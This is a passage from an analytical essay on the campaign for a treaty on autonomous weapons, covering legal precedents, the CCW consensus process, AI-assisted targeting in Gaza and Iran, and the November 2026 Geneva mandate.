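Two swarms fighting each other would probably fail the test in the 2021 guide, because nobody could predict how each would react to the other. The groups would add that such a fight could escalate quickly, a danger that Human Rights Watch raised again in 2021. But a pause for human decision is also most likely to lose the battle in this kind of fight, so the treaty would require states to give up the most where the speed argument is strongest.

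### The precedents

The groups wanted to show that states had accepted similar rules before. Human Rights Watch and the clinic found that the treaty's structure most closely matched that of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which protects civilians in war. The protocol contains a general duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, prohibitions on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, and duties to take precautions, such as verifying targets.

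They also found precedents for the idea of control. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines that their victims set off, but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. In 1969 the UN secretary-general reported that people could control chemical and biological agents in the air only as far as they could predict the weather, and worries about control contributed to the treaties against both kinds of weapon. The ban on blinding lasers, which they had long cited, showed that states could prohibit one use of a technology while armies kept other uses, such as aiming lasers at equipment.

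The bans on mines and gas are good precedents for requiring human control, but they offer less support for the argument about speed. Mines are objectionable because nobody decides when they explode, and gas because the wind can carry it anywhere. States could ban both without settling how many seconds a person needs to exercise control.

Rosert and Sauer had published a broader criticism in May 2020. They compared the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers, and concluded that its strategy was unlikely to work because it was modelled on earlier successes and did not suit the problem. *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a summary from Rosert's institute, IFSH, gives as a central reason that states cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category, the way they have banned other weapons. Autonomy is a function that an army can add to a tank, a drone or a ship's gun, so inspectors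 cannot count and destroy it as they can landmines. Rosert and Sauer therefore supported requiring meaningful human control over the critical steps in targeting.

This criticism applies more to the campaign's slogans than to its treaty proposal, which already centred on such a requirement. Both the 2019 proposal and Docherty's answers still ended with "Prohibit fully autonomous weapons". The groups came closest to replying that October, when Human Rights Watch conceded that "no single source constitutes a model response" and wrote that states should adapt the lessons of the past.

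The landmine precedent also fits better than the criticism suggests. Soldiers can set off a Claymore mine by remote control or rig it with a tripwire, and the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits only the second use. So states have already banned one way of operating a device without banning the device itself. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a software setting isn't visible the way a tripwire is.

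Sauer still thought in 2021 that binding rules were feasible and that the strategic and ethical risks of autonomy outweighed its military value. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic still supports the older model. Its *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) advises campaigners to adapt the approach while preserving its fundamental principles.

### Leaving a consensus forum

The groups also drew a lesson about procedure from the landmine campaign. By 2021 they thought most governments agreed on the outline of a treaty, and that the CCW's consensus rule was stopping those governments from negotiating it.

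In *Areas of Alignment* (2021), Human Rights Watch and the clinic reviewed what states had said at a CCW meeting the previous September. Of the 46 states that spoke, at least 30 used the term "human control", and at least 13 objected to using autonomous weapons against people. India was among the states that referred to "meaningful human control", but a year later it joined Russia and the United States in opposing new law.

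The CCW's review conference in December 2021 ended with a mandate to "consider proposals", although most states wanted a binding instrument. The following March, Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its representatives could not travel to Geneva, and delegates spent two of the meeting's five days on procedure.

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) urged states to negotiate outside the CCW, either in an independent process or through the UN General Assembly. It called for a process with a common purpose, majority voting, a firm deadline and wide participation. It pointed out that states had completed the landmine treaty in 14 months and the cluster munitions treaty in 15, after the CCW had failed to deal with either weapon adequately. Both negotiations allowed a two-thirds majority to decide substantive matters, though neither needed a vote. World Politics Review's *A Better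 Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* noted that the landmine and cluster munition campaigners had each left the CCW after one failed review conference, while the campaign against killer robots had stayed for two conference cycles.

In November, Human Rights Watch (2022) told the CCW that further delay would give developers more time to perfect the weapons. The groups were making their own argument about speed, applied to diplomacy rather than combat, and it is a good reason to leave a forum where one state can block any decision.

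Leaving has a drawback, however, because major military powers may not join the resulting treaty. In the landmine and cluster munition talks, states had to endorse a declaration supporting a treaty before they could take full part in the final negotiations. This made agreement easier by keeping out governments that disagreed, but China, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty. Human Rights Watch replied that reluctant states could join later, and again counted on stigma to influence the rest. As evidence, the groups had noted in 2021 that the United States had carried out only one cluster munition strike since the treaty banning those weapons was adopted.

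Stigma is weaker when a government thinks it needs the weapon. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. They had belonged to it for more than a decade while Russia stayed outside. If a government believed its rival's autonomous weapons would win because they were faster, it would have a similar reason to leave a treaty on such weapons or not to join one.

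## AI-assisted targeting and the treaty talks, 2023 to 2026

In 2012, the experts Human Rights Watch cited thought fully autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away. By November 2026, fighters had used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

It is less clear how autonomous those weapons are. ABC News cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few cases, but not widely. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the drones that kill civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, still controlled remotely by people. It also cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. That figure is weak evidence about autonomy because it doesn't separate the drones that people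 steered from any that chose their own targets.

### The human rights case

Human Rights Watch and the clinic published *A Hazard to Human Rights* in April 2025. The report relied on human rights law, whereas *Losing Humanity* had relied mostly on the law of war. Human rights law also applies in peacetime, so it covers police and border guards. The report argued that autonomous weapons would violate the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, and the principles of human dignity and non-discrimination.

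The groups' argument rests mainly on the right to life. Outside war, the police may kill only as a last resort, to protect life, and in proportion to the threat. An officer can talk to a man with a knife and notice that he is confused rather than dangerous, and the groups doubted that a machine could do either. Armed machines watching a protest would undermine the right of assembly if they kept people away. Privacy is at risk because developers may need mass surveillance to collect the data such weapons depend on. The concern about the right to a remedy is an older one, that nobody would answer for an unlawful killing. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, also cites the report's warning that the weapons could misidentify people and discriminate against vulnerable groups. The report proposed the treaty that the groups already wanted.

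The speed argument has little force in policing. Seconds can matter when police face an armed attacker, but police do not have to make decisions faster than a rival does, and they can often surround a building and wait. The human rights case adds less in war, where lawyers mostly use the law of war to decide whether a killing was arbitrary. The report therefore widened the case for a treaty but did little to address an admiral's concern about losing ships.

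Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, took a similar position in November 2026. According to Edwards, he called for prohibitions on systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control, and on autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". The words "or in practice" would help with a gap in the groups' 2019 proposal, since a drone that attacks motorcycles to kill their riders targets people in practice.

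### Software that proposes targets

Much of the AI used in recent wars has been in decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a person to approve. The groups had to decide what position to take on software that doesn't fire weapons itself.

The best-known example comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were Israeli intelligence officers, and one described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

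Stop Killer Robots responded that Lavender was not an autonomous weapon but raised serious concerns about automation bias and the loss of human control. In September 2024 Human Rights Watch examined Lavender and three other digital tools the Israeli army was using in Gaza. It warned that the tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that soldiers who used the tools might violate the laws of war.

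Both responses are sensible, but they create a problem for the groups' treaty. If a person approves each strike, the software is not a weapon that selects and engages targets, so neither the prohibitions nor the detailed duties of the 2019 proposal apply to it. Only the general obligation to keep human control might cover it, as Human Rights Watch had suggested in 2020.

*Losing Humanity* closed one loophole by treating a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisor had no time to override it. The 2019 proposal has no equally clear rule for someone who must approve every strike but has no time to check any of them, and its general obligation is much easier to evade than a detailed one would be. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name is formally in the loop, but may exercise less judgment than a sailor who watches an automatic gun for an hour, ready to stop it.

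### A thousand targets in a day

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, put more pressure on this kind of approval. Maven, an AI-enabled decision-support system for targeting from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). It reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision.

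A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one strike every 86 seconds. That interval doesn't measure how long anyone had to examine a target, because many people can work at once and can start days before the first aircraft takes off.

Suppose the military wanted a team to spend ten minutes on each of a thousand targets in a day. That would take 10,000 minutes, and a day has 1,440, so about seven teams would have to be at work at any moment, or 21 teams in eight-hour shifts. An hour for each target would take about 42 teams at a time, or 125 in shifts. Good analysts are scarce, but even 125 teams is a manageable number for a military that can hit a thousand targets in a day.

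The pace of the strikes does not show that human review was impossible. The pressure on reviewers came from the number of strikes, and a commander can relieve it with more reviewers, an earlier start or fewer strikes. The commander may have a good reason not to order fewer strikes, such as the need to destroy missiles before Iran could launch them. Attackers also have much less time to review a strike on a mobile launcher, which may drive away within ten minutes, than a strike on a building.

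One of the strikes hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Newsweek wrote that press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

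The three reported causes call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer with ten minutes and the same old file might well have approved the strike again. Extra time would have helped only if the reviewer could use it to find new information, such as a recent photograph of the building. If people ignored warnings, the military mishandled information it already had, which can happen with or without AI. Of the three causes, the groups have warned since 2012 only about over-reliance on AI. Without the Pentagon's findings, nobody outside the government can say how much each cause contributed, so Minab is not yet good evidence that AI-assisted targeting kills more civilians than older methods.

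The strike is better evidence about the treaty. If a person approved it, as the US military's use of Maven implies, a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves would not have prevented it. A duty to give reviewers enough time and current information might have prevented it, but the 2019 proposal applies that kind of duty to autonomous weapons.

### Why some governments oppose binding rules

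The United States set out its reasons in a working paper dated 4 November 2026, which Edwards describes. It argued that a new treaty is unnecessary because the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. It said no one had established that these weapons are inherently indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. It also argued that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can reduce the risk to civilians, and that states should not "hamper responsible innovation".

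This argument has some merit, because a weapon that recognises its target precisely may do less damage than a shell, as Benjamin Wittes argued against the groups in 2012. But it depends mostly on what counts as "appropriate". The groups' treaty would also allow many uses of autonomy against equipment, and the dispute is about who decides which uses are appropriate.

Washington also argued that governments could adopt non-binding rules sooner than a treaty and update them more quickly as technology changes. A treaty, it said, would create separate legal regimes, because only the countries that ratified it would have to obey it. That is true, but it applies to every treaty, including the CCW's own ban on blinding lasers. The argument about speed is harder to reconcile with the American proposal, which was for the CCW's expert group to spend five more years on a non-binding instrument, while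 the campaign wanted a treaty negotiated in one year.

The reasons Edwards reports for American opposition do not include the claim that combat has become too fast for people. Washington's concern about speed was how quickly rules could be amended. The groups could therefore win the argument about reaction time and still face American opposition, because a government that thinks existing law is sufficient will think so about slow weapons too.

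According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Russia and the United States preferred open-ended "discussions" to negotiations and voluntary "guidelines" to a protocol. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. The Straits Times reported that Israel also opposes legally binding rules. ABC News attributes the Russian and American positions to a wish for more freedom to develop these weapons. This is a journalist's account of their motives, but it is close to what the speed argument implies, which is that a state that expects its rivals to field fast weapons will not want to promise to go without them.

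### The proposals for a protocol

Under the CCW, states add rules for particular weapons in separate agreements called protocols, the last of which dates from 2003. In September 2026 the expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on a report containing a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticized the report for not fully reflecting the progress states had made, but called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Løvold thought the United States and Russia had heavily watered down the report.

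Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that states negotiate a protocol. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), they planned 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft. The plan left the choice of prohibitions to the negotiators.

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028. The campaign insisted on a strict one-year deadline. It said states should reject any mandate for less than a protocol, or with no specified outcome, as "a meaningless waste of resources".

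The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Four days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned that failing to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, had reported the day before that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Once the debate began, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year.

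The decisive bargaining took place behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the fullest account of it, partly from what delegates said in the corridors. The text changed in these steps:

1. By Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
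2. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", which would mostly restate existing law and add new rules "where appropriate". Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
3. During the night this became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". Then the presumption disappeared.
4. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
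5. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing agreement to any negotiations. The Straits Times also reported that Russia repeatedly took the floor on Friday with objections and minor amendments, and that Russian and American delegates huddled around the Swiss chair. The diplomats came out with a deal at 4:30 a.m., according to NPR. They have until 2028 to work out an instrument, which may or may not be legally binding.

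The absence of the word "convention" from the Geneva mandate probably matters more than the change of verb to "elaborate", which attracted the most attention. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. The Geneva mandate calls only for "an instrument", and because states must elaborate it by consensus, Russia or the United States can refuse in 2028 to make it binding.

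### The responses

Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying a treaty "puts civilians and humanity at risk". She described the technology already on the battlefield as "including AI in the targeting cycle", which suggests that the campaign now treats software that proposes targets as part of the same problem, even though its treaty was designed for weapons. ABC News reported that the campaign also lamented a "watered-down mandate". The conference took no decisive action, so it failed by the standard Human Rights Watch had set on 12 November.

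Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more positive. She called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted states to draft binding rules within a year, regretted the outcome. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology", a less tentative position than the Red Cross had taken in 2016.

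In October, the campaign had asked states to reject the kind of mandate that emerged. Any of the treaty's supporters could have blocked it, because the consensus rule gives them a veto too. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, explained their reluctance on Friday: "we cannot leave the table with empty hands". Their reluctance was understandable after a week of late nights, but it may have been a mistake. A collapse would have given the majority a clear reason to negotiate elsewhere, whereas two more years of talks give hesitant governments a reason to wait.

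### Counting the supporters

Everyone involved says that most states want a treaty, but the published numbers range from about 70 to 163. They count different things.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | Countries that voted on 29 October 2026, in a UN General Assembly committee, for negotiations on "an instrument" | Løvold |
| 130 | Countries that the campaign lists as supporting a legally binding instrument | Edwards |
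| About 100 | States in favour of binding rules, on the last scheduled day of the conference | The Straits Times |
| More than 70 | Countries that the campaign says are ready to move forward with negotiations | Edwards |

Halfway through the conference, the campaign published its own count, titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That count is lower than the tally of 130 probably because it is tied to the conference, while the 130 covers the whole world. Only 128 states belong to the CCW and several of those oppose a treaty, so some of the 130 must be non-members. Some governments may also have endorsed a treaty in New York years ago and said nothing in Geneva.

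The resolution received 163 votes in favor and five against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea), with nine abstentions. The vote is weak evidence of support for a treaty, because the resolution called for "an instrument" without saying that it had to be binding, so a government that wanted only guidelines could vote for it.

If the treaty's supporters do leave the CCW, the most useful figure will be the smallest one, the 70 governments that have said they are ready to start negotiations. Seventy would be plenty to open talks, but the United States, Russia and Israel, the three big arms producers that The Straits Times names as opponents, would be unlikely to take part.
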